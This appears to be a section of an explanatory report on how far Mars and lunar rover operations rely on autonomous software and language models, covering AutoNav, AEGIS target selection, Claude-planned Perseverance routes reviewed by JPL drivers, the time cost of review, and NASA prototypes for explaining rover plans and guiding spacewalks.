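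People also have to make up for AutoNav's limits. The farther a rover drives by itself, the less certain its position estimate becomes. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* gives Perseverance's longest autonomous drive as 699.9 meters over three days, and describes newer software that lets the rover work out where it is. Getting out of sand still takes a lot of human work. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that the team on Earth needed 39 sols to free the rover Opportunity after it got stuck in a ripple in 2005.

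AutoNav makes the December drives harder to interpret as a test of Claude. If a waypoint had led the rover toward a rock, AutoNav might have steered around it, and the drive would still have counted as a success. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 similarly hid a growing problem. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes for 10 December, which is a better check than the distance driven, but its account does not include a measurement of how far the routes diverged.

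### How the rover picks rocks to study

Perseverance also chooses some of its own scientific targets, using software called AEGIS. Its SuperCam instrument fires a laser at rocks to find out what they are made of. Scientists usually pick the rocks from pictures, but after a drive the rover may have spare hours before anyone on Earth can send it new targets.

AEGIS takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks and measures properties such as their size, brightness, shape and distance. It discards unsuitable rocks and ranks the rest by preferences the team set in advance. The default settings favor pale bedrock. AEGIS also rules out any target that would require pointing SuperCam too near the sun or firing the laser at the rover. If the rover or its arm has moved since AEGIS chose a target, it cancels the measurement.

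AEGIS had chosen 293 targets for Perseverance by 11 May 2026, according to JPL. During one 83-sol stretch of driving, SuperCam measured 112 targets, half of them chosen by AEGIS.

AEGIS's mistakes are fairly easy to explain because its selection criteria are explicit. Where rocks are scarce, it sometimes picks pale soil because its settings favor pale material. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing the sun, and the glare left AEGIS with no usable target, so the measurement did not take place. Francis and colleagues report that the team pointed the camera away from the west on later sols to avoid the problem.

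| | Claude's route | AutoNav | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software chose | Waypoints | The path between waypoints | Rocks to measure |
| What people set beforehand | Data and instructions | Waypoints and limits | Preferences and camera direction |
| When people could see the choice | Before the drive | After the drive | After the rover reported back |
| How they could correct it | Edit that route | Change the next drive | Change the next run |

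It is reasonable for operators to see the results of AutoNav and AEGIS late, because asking Earth about every rock would waste most of the day. The same goes for scheduling. Since October 2023, software on Perseverance has adjusted the timing of the rover's activities to suit conditions on Mars, which has cut its idle time significantly, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). By contrast, people can check a route planned from orbital pictures before the rover drives it, because the planning happens on Earth.

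### Whether an editable plan is enough

On a favorable reading, the drivers did not need to understand Claude as long as they could read, test and change its output. The December drives give this some support. The drivers found a weak point, fixed it without redoing the rest of the route, and had a simulation that did not depend on Claude's assessment of its own work.

There were only two drives, and the accounts come from the laboratory that ran them and the company that makes the model. Neither account gives the number of waypoints the drivers changed or compares Claude's route with one a person drew over the same ground. Anthropic reports that the plans needed only minor changes, which could mean that the plans were good or that the reviewers missed problems that did not matter on those two days.

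Errors that look plausible are worrying because the students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues and the people checking AI agents in the 2026 studies often missed them.

Language models may make this worse because they are good at imitating an expert's style. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as air traffic controllers. When given a sample transcript, eight produced wording closer to a real controller's, but the scores from an automated judge did not improve. The researchers concluded that "models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions". They recommended keeping the models outside the control loop, but thought they could draft routine messages for people.

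A rover route is probably easier to check than a conversation, because a driver can compare it with the terrain. Rover drivers are also experts, and no alarm is sounding while they work. None of these studies tested rover drivers, so nobody knows how many errors they would miss. JPL could find out by putting deliberate mistakes into some routes and counting how many the drivers catch.

The drivers caught the problem with the ripples by using pictures that Claude lacked. If engineers give Claude those pictures next time, its routes should improve, but the drivers will no longer have extra evidence for checking the routes. The simulation is a separate check, but it can presumably predict only hazards included in its terrain model. Similarly, Earth Observing-1's engineers missed an error about the radio transmitter because their simulation always showed the same voltage.

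### Whether review cancels the savings

JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic does not explain whether this forecast counts the time spent preparing the data for Claude or reviewing the result.

Let T be the time it takes to plan a route by hand, r the extra time for preparation and review, and p the probability that the drivers reject Claude's route and start again. If Claude halves the planning time before these costs, the average time per route is

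T/2 + r + pT

This is less than T only if r + pT < T/2. If a route takes four hours by hand and the extra work takes half an hour, Claude saves time as long as the drivers reject fewer than 37.5% of its routes. If the extra work takes two hours, Claude saves no time even if they never reject a route. The simulation adds little to r because the mission already uses it every day, so it is plausible that Claude saves time. But r can also be small because the drivers have stopped checking the routes closely.

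Anthropic lists less time spent on training as another benefit, but this could weaken the drivers' review of routes. Manzey and colleagues found some evidence that people lose the particular skill that software takes over. A driver who has rarely drawn a route may be worse at spotting a bad one.

### Language-model assistants in 2026

In October 2026, JPL still said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints, so Claude does not seem to have taken over the job. Researchers at Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center tried using a language model to explain a plan made by other software. Their prototype, described in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026), was built around a simulation based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near a pole of the Moon.

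The simulated rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 meters of ground and reach an exit point. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else. The rover's speed is uncertain and depends partly on its direction relative to the sun, because glare interferes with its cameras. A conventional planning program simulates many possible routes and picks one that should finish quickly, then uses the spare time for more surveying.

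A scientist can type a request to visit the sites in a different order, start at another time or drill somewhere else. The language model reruns the planner with that change and reports the result. It can also run a plan through the simulator many times to estimate how often the rover would finish in time. The scientist can therefore correct the plan by changing its conditions, but the language model cannot override the planner or change how heavily the planner penalizes lost time.

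Ho and colleagues found that 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output, which they describe as a nearly 65% improvement over the same model without access to the planning tools. The figure comes from a set of prepared questions, so it does not measure how often a scientist would notice an unfaithful answer.

The researchers instructed the model to base every factual claim on the user's question or a tool's result, which gives the scientist something to check the claim against. They also barred it from using technical terms such as "reward function". This makes the answers easier to read, but a scientist who wants to know how the planner weighs time against other goals will have to find that out another way.

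Astronauts may eventually use language models during spacewalks. *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity* (2026) describes a prototype that shows repair instructions in a headset. In a May 2026 study at Johnson Space Center, a person followed the instructions while doing the repairs by hand, and so could refuse a step that looked wrong. When the developers described the prototype that August, they had not yet published the full results and planned to compare its display with conventional checklists.
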